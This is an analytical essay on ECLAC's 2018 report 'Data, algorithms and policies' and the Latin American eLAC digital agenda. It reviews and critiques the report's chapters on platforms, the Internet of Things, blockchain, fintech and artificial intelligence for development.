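# ECLAC's 2018 report "Data, algorithms and policies" and the regional digital agenda

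## The regional digital agenda before 2018 and the making of the report

*Data, algorithms and policies* is a 178-page report on digital technology and economic development by the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish). ECLAC published it on 18 April 2018 as the main document for a ministerial conference that opened that day in Cartagena de Indias, Colombia. It puts three emerging technologies first: the Internet of Things (physical objects with sensors and software that collect and exchange data over a network), blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep under common rules, without a central record-keeper) and artificial intelligence. On 20 April, the governments at the conference adopted a new version of eLAC, the digital agenda that the region has renewed every few years since 2005.

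The UN's Economic and Social Council created ECLAC in 1948 and based it in Santiago, Chile. The commission does research, compiles statistics, advises governments and brings their ministers together. It cannot bind governments, and under its terms of reference it needs a government's agreement to act in that country. A document like the 2018 report therefore has an effect only if it persuades ministers and the officials who draft for them.

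The preparations for eLAC2018, the version of the agenda that preceded Cartagena, illustrate how this works. In *Working paper on the eLAC 2018 Digital Agenda*, Williams (2015) reviewed the draft for ECLAC's Caribbean office and proposed two more objectives, one on regional coordination of universal service funds, which pay for telecommunications where the market does not provide them, and one on a shared infrastructure for geographic data. Williams then invited Caribbean governments to use the paper in working out their own amendments, which was as far as ECLAC's role allowed.

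### From Rio de Janeiro to eLAC2018

The regional conversation began in 2000 with a declaration in Florianópolis, Brazil, on access to information and communications technologies. CEPAL (2018) traces the first plan to a 2003 meeting in Bávaro, in the Dominican Republic, where governments prepared for the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that met in Geneva that year and in Tunis in 2005. Since then ministers have adopted each version of the agenda at a conference, and officials have met between conferences to review progress. Patiño, Poveda and Martínez (2018), in *Monitoreo de la Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe eLAC2018*, set out the sequence:

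| Version | Ministers adopted it in | Review meeting |
|---|---|---|
| eLAC2007 | Rio de Janeiro, June 2005 | Buenos Aires, October 2007 |
| eLAC2010 | San Salvador, February 2008 | Montevideo, September 2010 |
| eLAC2015 | Lima, November 2010 | Quito, October 2012 |
| eLAC2015, work plan for 2013–2015 | Montevideo, April 2013 | San José, October 2014 |
| eLAC2018 | Mexico City, August 2015 | Santiago, August 2017 |

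Most versions of the agenda run for two or three years, but the Lima plan ran for five, with a work plan to update it halfway through. The lists of goals were long at first (30 goals and 70 activities in eLAC2007, 83 goals in eLAC2010) and had shrunk to 23 objectives by eLAC2018.

ECLAC's infographic *La revolución digital* shows who follows up the agenda's objectives. The ministerial conference is at the top. Below it are a national focal point for each government, ECLAC as technical secretariat, working groups on particular subjects, and observers from companies, civil society and the technical community. ECLAC also measures progress with statistical indicators, but the arrangement includes no penalty for governments that do little.

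Alicia Bárcena, ECLAC's executive secretary at the time of the Cartagena conference, described the concerns of the earlier decade as computers and telephones, fixed and mobile networks, broadband, and convincing ministries that digital technology belonged at the centre of their decisions. Her description also fits much of eLAC2018. Its first five objectives covered access to digital services, radio spectrum, cables and Internet exchange points (places where networks hand traffic to one another directly), investment in broadband, and the switch to digital television. The agenda also covered electronic government, health, education and online commerce. Objective 9 asked governments to encourage the adoption, development and transfer of "new technological trends", but did not name any.

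### The 2015 paper and the industrial Internet

Ministers adopted eLAC2018 at their fifth conference, in Mexico City from 5 to 7 August 2015. ECLAC's paper for that meeting, *The new digital revolution* (Peres, 2016), already contained much of the thinking behind the 2018 report. Peres drafted it from colleagues' background documents, and ECLAC revised it a year later, so some of its figures postdate the conference.

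The paper starts with a success, the rise in internet users from 20.7% of the region's population in 2006 to 54.4% in 2015, although the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 79.6%. Progress was very uneven. Of the 17 countries ECLAC compared, Chile had the highest share of users and Nicaragua the lowest, and the gap between them grew from 31 percentage points in 2006 to 56.5 in 2014. In Peru and Paraguay, the richest fifth of households were more than 50 times as likely to have an internet connection as the poorest fifth.

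Peres was more worried that the region had succeeded in buying digital technology but made very little of it. Technical progress came from outside the region and affected the economy almost entirely through private consumption, while the capacity to produce hardware, software and applications was weak and concentrated in two or three countries. The region also could not rely on consumption to carry the expansion much further, because forecasts of economic growth for 2015–2017 were barely a third of the rates between 2003 and 2012.

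This is why the paper is subtitled "From the consumer Internet to the industrial Internet". The consumer Internet connects people to shops, media and each other, while the industrial Internet connects machines, parts and whole production systems. Sensors monitor a physical process, software builds a virtual copy of it, the system uses that copy to make decisions locally, and machines and people exchange the results in real time. Peres takes an example from the management writers Michael Porter and James Heppelmann. A tractor is first fitted with software and then connected to a network. It then becomes part of a system of farm equipment, with planters and combine harvesters, and that system is finally linked to others for weather data, irrigation and seed selection. By the last step, much of the value lies in the data that pass between the machines.

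Peres takes his figures for the gains to firms from the World Economic Forum, which credited predictive maintenance (repairing a machine when its data indicate a coming fault) with cutting repair times by 12% and maintenance costs by about 30%, and with eliminating nearly 70% of failures. These figures are for firms in general, and Peres concedes that such aims might seem remote from the vast majority of companies in Latin America and the Caribbean. The state of the region's networks supports his point. Most of the advanced applications the paper lists needed between 38 and 74 megabits per second. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks could supply that, but just over 5% of the region's mobile connections were 4G in December 2015. Fibre to the premises made up 3.5% of fixed connections in 2014.

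The paper's main proposal was a regional digital market, in which governments would harmonize their rules so that firms could sell digital goods and services across the region's borders. SELA's *To Compete in the Global Economy* (2015), a notice from an intergovernmental body for economic cooperation, describes it as a common bloc with uniform rules and institutions. The argument for such a market is that digital firms benefit from size. A digital platform is an online service that creates value by connecting two or more groups of users, such as buyers and sellers. It usually benefits from network effects, meaning that its value to one user changes when others join. A firm confined to one small country is therefore at a disadvantage against a global rival, in addition to having higher costs per customer. Only one Latin American company ranked among the world's 20 largest online retailers.

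The proposal and the diagnosis both reappear in 2018. Between the two papers, ECLAC had to report on how the region was doing under its existing agenda.

### What the monitoring of eLAC2018 found

The monitoring report was another of the Cartagena papers and came out in April 2018. Patiño and Poveda worked at ECLAC, and Martínez worked at Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre for statistics on the information society.

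Mobile networks had done best. By 2017, 4G signals reached 70% of the population, and 4G connections had risen from 51 million in 2015 to 113 million at the end of 2016. Patiño and colleagues point out that coverage only means that people live within range of a signal. Use was lower, with 56% of the population using the Internet in 2016 and only about half of households connected at home. Governments were also slow to release radio spectrum. By March 2017 they had assigned an average of about 351 megahertz to mobile services, or 27% of what the International Telecommunication Union had recommended for 2015. Eighteen new Internet exchange points opened between 2015 and 2017, 15 of them in Argentina and Brazil.

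In the five countries with recent surveys, between 68% and 98% of firms used the Internet, but far fewer took orders over it, from 5% in Peru to 24% in Chile. The region scored 47 on a UN index of readiness for electronic commerce, compared with a world average of 54 and 87 for developed economies. The region's spending on research and development had risen slightly, from 0.63% of GDP in 2009 to 0.74% in 2014, when OECD countries spent about 2.3%.

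Digital legislation in the region was uneven. Of the 20 countries in a UN review, more than 80% had legislation on electronic transactions and signatures, and 90% had rules on intellectual property. Only half had rules on data protection, and only 10% had rules on cybercrime and information security. Because the regional agenda was about to turn to technologies that rely on personal data, the lack of data protection rules in half the countries matters more than cable infrastructure.

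In public administration, policy frameworks also seemed to be more advanced than results. About 73% of the countries examined had a digital government strategy and 77% had an open data portal, yet the region's score on the UN's e-government index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.49 to 0.51 between 2014 and 2016. In health, nine of 14 countries had a policy on electronic or remote care in 2015, and eight had a national electronic medical records system.

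It is impossible to tell how much of this eLAC2018 brought about. The plan's first eleven objectives are for governments to promote, strengthen or stimulate things, and none includes a numerical target. Several indicators are also too old to show the plan's effects, since the data on legislation and health date from 2015, the year ministers adopted it. The data on the spread of television standards came from Wikipedia. Patiño and colleagues complain repeatedly about the shortage of recent and comparable statistics, and their work is best read as a description of the region in about 2016.

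### How ECLAC made the 2018 report

Officials had already met in Santiago to evaluate eLAC2018. The trade news outlet Convergencialatina reported that the ministers' next meeting, in Colombia, would focus on a new agenda, eLAC2020. ECLAC needed a main document for that meeting and turned to mostly the same people as in 2015.

Mario Cimoli, the acting deputy executive secretary, coordinated the work, and Castillo, Jordán and colleagues (2018) drafted the text. Five of the seven drafters (Mario Castillo, Valeria Jordán, Jorge Patiño, Wilson Peres and Fernando Rojas) had contributed to the 2015 paper, which Cimoli and Castillo had coordinated. Patiño had also helped write the monitoring report. The other two drafters were Sebastián Rovira and Nunzia Saporito. This continuity helps explain why the 2018 report reads in places like a sequel. It also means that a small group within ECLAC both assessed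 the old agenda and argued for the subjects of the next one.

In the foreword, Bárcena explained the change of subject by saying that issues the region had considered "only incipient, or even academic" in August 2015 had since emerged strongly onto the agenda, as the Internet of Things, blockchain and artificial intelligence spread quickly and at the same time. This is only half true of the Internet of Things. The 2015 paper had already defined it, named its industrial use in the subtitle, and repeated a forecast of 28 billion connected objects by 2020. The 2018 report put the number in 2017 at about 8 billion. Bárcena's explanation fits blockchain and artificial intelligence better, since neither has a heading in the 2015 paper's table of contents and each has a chapter in the 2018 report.

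Half of the region's households were still offline, and Castillo and colleagues accept that efforts to close this gap in access must continue. They argue for moving on to new subjects anyway because the region now adopts new technologies with a shorter delay than before, and so has a chance to take part while standards and business models are not yet settled.

The seven chapters cover, in order, the Internet of Things, blockchain, digital platforms, training in digital skills, fintech (firms that provide financial services digitally), the industrial Internet in advanced manufacturing, and the use of artificial intelligence to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 for 2030. Bárcena promised policy recommendations at the end of each chapter. The chapters on the Internet of Things, platforms and skills end with a section of recommendations, but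 those on fintech and manufacturing end with general conclusions.

Outside consultants helped to prepare the chapters, and ECLAC credits them at the start of each one. It credits the blockchain chapter to José Bravo de Goyeneche and Jens Hardings, both on the staff of Kawin SpA, a private company in Santiago, but does not say what Kawin sold. A minister reading the chapter could not tell whether the company stood to gain if governments adopted blockchain. The omission does not prove that anything is wrong with the chapter, but a UN body that advises governments on a new technology ought to have supplied this information.

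Hardings held a doctorate in computer science from the University of Chile and had taught there and at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile before moving into company boards, new ventures and consulting. In *Blockchain*, an article from about 2017 for a University of Chile magazine, he expected many disappointments once things settled down, but thought that even partly fulfilling a fraction of the technology's promises would have an important effect on society. He also calculated that the Bitcoin network, the first blockchain, drew at least 393 megawatts of electricity, equal to about 1.8% of Chile's installed generating capacity.

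## April 2018: what the report said about data, platforms and connected technologies

In the introduction to the 2018 report, Castillo and colleagues explain the economics of data by comparing data with oil. The comparison was already familiar. The Uruguayan journalist Roberto Bissio traces it to Clive Humby, a British mathematician who said in 2006 that data were the new oil. Bissio adds that data, like oil, benefit those who refine and sell them more than the communities they come from.

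"Data, algorithms and policies" agrees that data fuel the new technologies, but points out that data differ from a fuel such as oil in how they can be used. Oil can be burned only once, whereas data are non-rival, meaning that one firm can use a record and leave it intact for every other firm. Copying and moving data costs almost nothing. Data also yield increasing returns to scale, because algorithms make more accurate predictions when they learn from more examples.

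These properties of data have conflicting implications, which the report does not spell out. Non-rivalry is a reason to share data widely, since one user's use leaves no less for others. But increasing returns favour whoever already has the most data, and a firm can keep its data to itself however little they cost to copy. A platform with many users collects more data, which it uses to improve its service and attract more users. In February 2018 Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba had a combined market value of about US$ 4.6 trillion, and they were using their expertise to move into cloud computing, finance, retail and health care.

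Castillo and colleagues saw problems here for competition, taxation, privacy and security. Consumers give up their data in return for a free service, many firms make poor use of the data they hold, and governments fail to anticipate new business models. Other authorities had begun to respond. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was to apply from 25 May 2018, even to foreign firms that served people in the Union, and several European finance ministers wanted to tax digital companies where they earned their profits. Castillo and colleagues called for new policies and a new governance structure. They expected solutions to take time, and advised the region in the meantime to innovate, adopt the technologies and seek a say in international decisions. They discussed the region's own rules for data and platforms in later chapters.

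"Data, algorithms and policies" presented the region's shrinking delay in adopting new technologies as a reason for hope. Fixed telephones reached a quarter of households in Latin America and the Caribbean 76 years later than in the United States. The delay in reaching 25% of the population was nine years for the Internet, seven for mobile phones and three for smartphones. For online financial services, the delay was one year in some countries.

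These figures measure only when people start to use a technology, so a sceptic could give them little weight. A smartphone reaches Lima soon after Chicago because the same few companies sell it in both places. The lags are therefore compatible with Peres's 2015 complaint that the region bought digital technology but produced little of it. "Data, algorithms and policies" does include some evidence about production. The region had 7% of the world's developers for the Internet of Things, roughly its share of the world economy, and eight of its nine "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than US$ 1 billion) had digital business models.

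### How platforms grow

Guillermo Cruz, a consultant, wrote the chapter on platforms and took much of its economics from a 2016 working document of the European Commission. A direct network effect works within one group of users. When somebody joins Facebook, for example, it becomes more useful to that person's friends. An indirect effect works between groups, as when more buyers make a marketplace more attractive to sellers. Indirect effects can be lopsided, since advertisers want a large audience but the audience gains nothing directly from more advertisers. A new platform also has a coordination problem, because neither group will come until the other is there. Some platforms solve this by letting one group in free and recovering the cost from the other.

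Data strengthen a platform that has passed this stage. Cruz distinguishes economies of scale, which come from the volume of data, from economies of scope, which come from their variety. A company that knows what people search for, watch and buy can match them with products better than one that knows only what they buy.

How easily a rival can enter a market depends partly on whether customers use one platform for a given purpose ("single-homing") or several ("multi-homing"). Many people carry several payment cards and can add another without giving one up, whereas a phone runs one operating system, so its owner has to give up the old one to adopt a new one. At the end of 2016, 99.6% of the smartphones sold worldwide ran Google's Android or Apple's iOS, and both companies' app stores took 30% of the price of a paid app. Cruz describes single-homing as a business model and draws no conclusion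 from it for competition policy.

For the region's position he relies on a 2016 survey by Peter Evans and Annabelle Gawer for the Center for Global Enterprise, a research organization. They covered 176 platform companies with a total value of more than US$ 4.3 trillion:

| Origin | Platforms | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 72% |
| Asia | 82 | 22% |
| Latin America and Africa together | 3 | 2% |

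Even the 2% may overstate Latin America's share. The report's chapter on industry uses the same survey and counts a South African firm among the 25 leading platform companies. None of the three was an innovation platform, the kind on which other firms build their own products. The region did have one large marketplace, Mercado Libre, with 160 million active users in 2016, nearly as many as eBay.

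To find out what was holding platforms back, Cruz compared Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru with the United States on 20 indicators. He expressed each country's value as a share of the US value and coloured it red below 40%, yellow between 40% and 80%, and green above 80%. For example, the United States spent 2.8% of GDP on research and development. Brazil spent 1.2%, which is 43% of the US value, so it was yellow. Chile spent 0.4%, which is 14% of the US value, so it was red, as were the other four countries.

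The method is easy to follow, but it applies the same calculation to very different measures. Several indicators are World Economic Forum scores on a scale from 1 to 7. Argentina scored 2.0 for the availability of venture capital and the United States scored 4.5, so Argentina got 44% of the US score and a yellow cell. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the scores would be 1.0 and 3.5, and Argentina would get 29% and a red cell. The results also don't fit the advice well, since all six countries were green for entrepreneurial culture, but Cruz ends the chapter by urging them to build a stronger one.

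### Light rules for platforms

Most of his recommendations would help any business: better logistics, wider use of electronic payments, faster broadband, less red tape, and more venture capital and engineers. He also wants governments to publish more of their data. He generally favours light rules on the governance questions the introduction raised.

He recommends "safe harbour" provisions, which limit a platform's liability for what its users post. These make sense for a small company, which cannot check every post or listing in advance and would delete a lot of lawful material to be safe if it faced a lawsuit over each one. But they also protect very large companies that choose which posts to promote and sell advertising beside them.

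Cruz also wants rules that allow "permissionless innovation", which means that firms may launch services without prior approval and regulators intervene case by case, on evidence, after weighing the costs and benefits. This makes sense where nobody can predict which services will be useful or harmful. But because of the network effects he describes earlier in the chapter, most users may have gathered on one platform and its rivals may have closed by the time a regulator has evidence of harm.

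The report follows the trade economist Kati Suominen in advising governments not to impose data localization laws, which require firms to keep data inside a country, on online services. A Uruguayan firm that had to rent servers in every country where it had customers would lose much of the benefit of selling across borders.

IT for Change, a non-governmental organization in India, argued almost the reverse the same month in a submission to a UN expert group on electronic commerce. Bissio published an extract in Spanish. IT for Change calls developing countries "data mines" where foreign companies extract data and leave, at best, low-grade processing. In its view, allowing data to flow freely ignores the unequal terms on which "intelligence-rich" and "intelligence-poor" nations compete. It wants countries to control data from critical sectors, build public infrastructure for digital intelligence,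 and pass laws to curb the platforms' excesses in areas such as labour, privacy and consumer protection. Platforms in key sectors would have to share some of their data with public agencies so that small local firms could use it to build products.

The proposal for compulsory sharing follows more directly from ECLAC's account of data than Cruz's advice does. If data are non-rival, a platform that shares them still has them but loses the advantage of being the only one. The call for national control is weaker. The extract is a short polemic that uses Amazon as its main example, and it does not address what localization would cost small exporters or what a government might do with so much information about its citizens.

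Cruz and IT for Change partly answer different questions. He asks how a small Latin American platform can get started, and light rules are sensible for that purpose. The introduction, like IT for Change, focuses on companies that are already enormous. Governments could impose stricter duties on companies above a certain size, but Cruz's recommendations don't distinguish between large and small companies. They mention competition policy only once, as a possible place for incentives to invest in research.

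ECLAC had people working on competition policy for digital markets. De Furquim, Núñez Reyes and Pereira Dolabella (2018), in *Políticas de competencia para una economía digital*, examined trends in the field, with an emphasis on data protection, and discussed mergers and new business models. The main report thanks two of them, Júlia de Furquim and Georgina Núñez, for their contributions, so it is odd that so little of this work reached its advice on platforms. The concern persisted in 2019, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote in the preface to the *Informe sobre la Economía Digital 2019* (2019), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, that digital wealth had gone to a small number of people, companies and countries, and that existing policies would probably keep things that way.

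### The Internet of Things and blockchain

Omar de León, another consultant, wrote the chapter on the Internet of Things with Jordán and Rojas, two of the report's drafters. Much of it concerns low-power wide-area networks, which carry short messages from cheap sensors up to about 10 kilometres away. The radio chip costs no more than US$ 2 and the battery can last ten years. A sensor that lasts this long may outlast the spectrum plan in force when it was installed, and rival networks use incompatible technologies. De León and colleagues therefore want common standards across as many countries as possible, so that no supplier can lock its customers in. They see no urgent need to reserve radio spectrum for these devices, but want regulators to make sure that existing licences do not exclude them. They also recommend moving to IPv6, a version of the Internet's addressing system with enough addresses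 for all the new devices. Governments can help by buying the services, since a public contract gives a supplier an early customer and something to advertise.

Low cost also makes the devices harder to protect. It is hard to obtain consent through a small sensor, and a cheap one cannot run sophisticated encryption. The chapter recommends anonymizing data as soon as they leave the device or reach the first collection point, securing the network in several layers, and designing equipment that accepts software updates. De León and colleagues do not want privacy rules to go too far, because data from transport and health systems could improve public policy, and like Cruz they warn against data localization. They do not say who should make manufacturers pay for security that customers cannot see, so their advice depends on manufacturers' goodwill.

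In the blockchain chapter, Bravo de Goyeneche and Hardings were much more excited about their subject. A blockchain groups transactions into blocks, and each block contains a "hash" of the previous one, a code that a program calculates from that block's contents. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash and makes every later block invalid. In the Bitcoin network, computers called miners search for a new block whose hash falls below a target number, and the owner of the successful computer earns bitcoins and fees. The holder of an asset can transfer it only with a secret code called a private key.

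"Data, algorithms and policies" described blockchain as unusually open to Latin America and the Caribbean. The technology had no geographical centre for the region to be far from, its code was public, and good teaching materials were easy to find. Developers could write applications for Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, without building any infrastructure, because its miners supplied the computers and electricity. Several countries already had communities of developers. Governments could use tamper-proof records to trace public money, which would help them fight corruption and improve weak tax collection.

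The same features bring blockchain into conflict with the state. A court can order somebody to hand over an asset, but it cannot move the asset without the private key, and many of the miners are outside its jurisdiction. Bravo de Goyeneche and Hardings write that the technology calls into question the state's monopoly on public services and the need for a single legal order in its territory, yet they urge governments to adopt it soon. In their best example, a hacker exploited a programming error in 2016 to drain much of the money from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and more than half of the mining community voted to return it. This suggests that the conflict is less absolute than they make out, because people could override the code when enough of them wanted to, though no court took part in the decision.

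The anti-corruption argument is also incomplete. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed a record since it was entered, but if an official enters a false invoice, the false record becomes permanent. The chapter discusses "oracles", the services that feed outside information into a blockchain, and the incentives meant to keep them accurate. It does not discuss false entries in public spending records, where the problem would matter most.

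### Fintech, industry and the forecasts

The advantages of data are easier to see in fintech. The Brazilian firm Nubank assessed credit applicants using 2,000 to 3,000 variables, while banks used about ten. Online marketplaces such as Amazon and Alibaba could lend to small sellers because they had the sellers' sales data and could deduct repayments directly. By 2017 the region had 703 fintech start-ups in 15 countries, most of them in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and Chile.

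Patiño, Poveda and the consultant Leonardo Mena drew on a questionnaire that ECLAC sent to financial regulators in January and February 2018. One institution in each of 11 countries answered. The questions covered the likely impact of fintech, its legal treatment, and its opportunities and risks. The regulators expected the greatest impact in payments and transfers, followed by collective credit and investment. They named cybersecurity as the main risk and saw little danger of insolvency or a shortage of liquidity. Brazil's regulator was among the least impressed by fintech, although Brazil was one of the two largest markets.

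Eight of the 11 countries had recent rules or expected some soon. Mexico was furthest ahead, with a law of March 2018 on electronic payments, crowdfunding and virtual assets. Eight is a slight overcount, because the Brazilian rules that ECLAC lists date from 2013 and did not deal specifically with fintech. The survey is a useful record of official opinion, but only one institution answered for each country, and Chile is missing.

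Castillo and colleagues draw on it and the wider literature to recommend patience. They advise regulators to set up specialist units, use digital tools for supervision, cooperate across borders and let firms test products in controlled settings known as sandboxes. This advice is easier to defend than the equivalent advice for platforms, because most fintech firms were small and provided a single service, so a mistake by one would not endanger the financial system.

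For the chapter on industry, Castillo and Nicolo Gligo analysed about 40,000 mergers and acquisitions between 1990 and 2016. They found that firms increasingly made deals outside their own sector, with software companies at the centre. They expected the industrial Internet to leave more room for specialist producers than the consumer Internet had, but warned that a few platforms might come to dominate it too.

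"Data, algorithms and policies" also rightly urged caution about market forecasts. It cited estimates of 20 billion connected devices in 2020 from the research firm Gartner, 30 billion from its competitor IDC, 50 billion from Cisco, which sells network equipment, and 75 billion from the bank Morgan Stanley. Gartner's own counts rose from 6.4 billion in 2016 to 8.4 billion in 2017, or 31%. At that rate there would be about 19 billion devices in 2020, close to Gartner's forecast. The number would have to grow by 81% a year to reach Cisco's figure, and more than double every year to reach Morgan Stanley's.

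The forecasts for 2025 are harder to test. One put the value of the Internet of Things at between US$ 3.9 trillion and US$ 11.1 trillion a year, but this was a "potential" impact, which national accounts don't record. Huawei and Oxford Economics forecast that the digital economy would grow from 15.5% of the world economy in 2016 to more than 24% in 2025. The digital economy was growing twice as fast as the world economy at the time. If that ratio held, the world economy would have to grow by about 5% a year for the forecast to come true, well above its usual rate after inflation. McKinsey expected fintech to leave banks' 2025 profits from consumer finance 60% lower than they would have been without it, so banks could report record profits that year without proving the forecast wrong.

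## April 2018: what the report said about artificial intelligence and skills

The last chapter of the 2018 report is about artificial intelligence and the Sustainable Development Goals. Castillo and colleagues credit it to Martin Hilbert and Supreet Mann of the University of California, Davis, who drew on their own paper, *AI4D*, which was then unpublished. Mann and Hilbert (2018) dated the paper 20 March, four weeks before the Cartagena conference, but did not post it online until 1 July, so a minister could not have checked the evidence behind the chapter in April.

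Hilbert and Mann start with the volume of digital information, which was growing by nearly 30% a year and so more than doubling every three years. Nobody can read 500 million tweets a day, so people leave the filtering to algorithms. Older "expert systems" followed rules that programmers wrote, such as a definition of a car as something with four wheels and a certain size. Machine learning, which they treat as almost the same thing as AI, finds patterns in examples. The translation engine that Google launched in 2006 learned without grammar rules, from at least 150 million words of parallel text in two languages and more than a billion words in each language separately.

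The chapter exaggerates how much AI already controlled. It counts anti-lock brakes as AI. It claims that society delegates three quarters of its decisions about distributing resources to machines, but that figure is the share of trades on US stock exchanges that algorithms carried out. It also claims that society delegates a third of its decisions about procreation to machines. That figure is the share of US marriages that began online, and couples who met that way still decided for themselves whether to have children.

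The passage on AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, contains plain errors. Hilbert and Mann quote the champion Fan Hui, who called one of its moves "not a human move", and then write that the champion left the room in confusion, came back 15 minutes later and lost. Fan was only watching; the player who left was Lee Sedol of South Korea, and Quartz's *It's not a human move*, from the week of the match in March 2016, names him as the loser. Fan had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, which may explain the mix-up. Hilbert and Mann also write that AlphaGo used data on more plays than there are atoms in the universe. Go has more possible positions than that, but no computer could examine them all. *AI4D* (Mann and Hilbert, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the work, leaves AlphaGo out.

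### The four Rs of deep learning

Deep learning is machine learning with a network of many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a non-linear function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Hilbert and Mann identify four features of these systems, call them the four Rs, and connect each one with development.

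"Representation" is the network's ability to learn which features of the data matter without being told. In an older medical system, a doctor looked at a scan and typed in what she saw, and the program calculated the probability that the patient needed surgery. A deep network works directly from the scan. The chapter's example is a face recognition network that detects local patterns of contrast, then facial features, then faces, and finally a specific person, the singer Shakira. This ability is useful where specialists are scarce, and it lets a system learn features specific to a place before an expert has described them.

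"Reuse" includes transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, there are many photographs of house cats but few of wild snow leopards. A network that has learned about eyes, ears and fur from house cats needs far fewer pictures to learn to recognize a snow leopard, though it also carries over anything it learned about house cats that is untrue of leopards. Likewise, a health ministry with a few hundred local X-rays could start from a network already trained on a foreign hospital's much larger collection. Of the four ideas, this one has held up best, since developers went on to build large language models by training them on a huge body of text and then adapting them to many tasks.

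"Robustness" comes from convolutional networks, which slide a small filter of a few dozen pixels across a picture. Moving the picture and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering it and then moving the output, so the network detects a face in the corner as easily as one in the centre. Hilbert and Mann infer that such systems suit the "heavily context-dependent, volatile" conditions of development. That does not follow, because this property only concerns an object's position within a picture. A rural clinic differs from a city hospital in its patients and equipment, and the filter does not correct for those differences.

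Regularization is any change to a learning method that aims to reduce errors on new data, even if it does not reduce errors on the training data. It deals with overfitting, which happens when a model learns details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. For example, a model that learned to predict harvests from one unusual year might treat that year's weather as normal. Hilbert and Mann admit that regularization is as much an art as a science, and they use it as an analogy for deciding which lessons from one country apply in another.

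Mann and Hilbert describe the links between deep learning and development as "natural metaphors" in the abstract of their 2018 paper, which is fair. The link works well for reuse, because a shortage of data is a real problem in poor countries and transfer learning can reduce it. The link is weak for robustness, where the two fields share little more than the word.

### The 24 cases

To see what AI was doing for development in practice, Hilbert and Mann collected 24 case studies. They used a random path and snowball sampling, in which one example leads to the next, and described the process as fairly unstructured because they had not expected to find so many interesting examples. The cases touched nine of the 17 goals. In the 2020 article, Mann and Hilbert give the number for each:

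| Sustainable Development Goal | Cases |
|---|---|
| Good health | 11 |
| Sustainable cities | 4 |
| Responsible consumption and production | 4 |
| Quality education | 3 |
| Zero hunger | 2 |
| Gender equality | 2 |
| Life below water | 2 |
| Life on land | 2 |
| Economic growth | 1 |

The numbers add up to 31 because some cases served more than one goal. They are also approximate, since the article lists the diagnosis of tuberculosis and cataracts under zero hunger. No case addressed the goals on poverty or inequality.

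Hilbert and Mann sorted the cases into four uses. In one of these, "remote intelligence", a telecommunications network brings a well-trained system to a place that lacks experts. A survey in Uganda found that half of rural health centres had a microscope, but only 17% of those had anyone trained to diagnose malaria with it, so fewer than one centre in ten could do the test. Researchers had built a prototype that finds malaria parasites in images of blood, and a mobile phone attached to a portable microscope could take the images. This reduces the need for experts more than the need for equipment, because a centre still needs a microscope.

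"Local intelligence" means adapting a system to local conditions. In Colombia, researchers used an algorithm from neuroscience to analyse climate and rice crop data, and produced recommendations for individual towns. According to the chapter, the forecasts helped 170 farmers avoid heavy losses and raise their yields "from one to three tons of rice per hectare". The 2020 article estimates the avoided losses at US$ 3.6 million, or about US$ 21,000 per farmer, but describes the gain in yield as a potential improvement of 1 to 3 tons per hectare. The chapter misreported this potential gain as an actual tripling of yields.

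The third use, "augmented, virtual and replicated reality", covers systems that copy or simulate part of the world. The food company NotCo's program Giuseppe analyzes the molecular make-up of animal products and looks for plants that could imitate them. The company's mayonnaise uses basil, peas and potatoes instead of eggs. This category also includes a phone game that takes women and girls through a pregnancy in nine minutes. In the article, Mann and Hilbert describe the machines that guide the game as "preprogrammed", which makes it sound more like the rule-following software they contrast with modern AI.

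"Fine-grained reality" means using detailed data to see what coarser statistics miss. One application uses computer vision and analyses pupils' feelings to identify those who are struggling at school. Hilbert and Mann present this as a way to give every child a good education, but do not ask whether the children or their parents would agree to it.

A sample like this can show that a use exists and is a reasonable basis for categories, but it can't show how common the uses were or how often they worked. Snowball sampling tends to find projects that people have already written about, and they write less about the ones that fail. Mann and Hilbert acknowledged most of these limits in 2020. They called the sample nonrepresentative, explained that they had to rely on written reports because they had no global travel budget, and noted that some cases were only pilots or initial concepts. The chapter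 the ministers received includes only the caveat that its list of features may not be exhaustive.

Even the 2020 article generalizes too far from one result. In one case, neural networks correctly predicted 7.6% more of the patients who developed cardiovascular disease than older statistical methods did. Since such diseases cause 31% of all deaths, Mann and Hilbert multiply the two figures and conclude that neural networks could better predict 2.4% of deaths worldwide, or about 1.4 million a year. They assume that the result from one set of patients holds in every country, including those with hardly any medical records, which is the same mistake they warn developing countries about in the rest of the article.

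### Global efficiency and local diversity

That warning is the best part of the chapter. A deep network can in theory combine general knowledge with local detail, but training is expensive and mostly takes place in rich countries, so the systems learn from those countries' data. Reusing a finished system abroad costs less than training another one, which makes AI affordable for poor countries but also pushes them towards systems that fit them badly. Hilbert and Mann fear "the global indoctrination of first-world intelligence".

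The 2020 article gives two examples of this. A disease's mutations vary between populations, so a model trained on cancer cells from New York and Berlin could give dangerous diagnoses elsewhere. A system trained to read drone images of roads in one region might misread roads built differently in another.

Hilbert and Mann call this overfitting, but the term makes the remedy less clear. Developers usually check for overfitting by testing a model on new cases from the same population. A cancer model could pass that test with new patients in New York and still fail in rural Guatemala, because it learned patterns that hold in New York but not there. The usual regularization methods would not fix this. Somebody has to collect local data, first to find out whether the model fails and then to retrain it.

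Mann and Hilbert describe the difficulties of BlackBox Solutions, a small start-up in Guatemala that wanted to adapt Google's free machine-learning tools to local conditions. Its staff often spent their days extracting data from PDFs that municipalities had given them, and the country's laws kept the company from hiring programmers remotely or raising capital.

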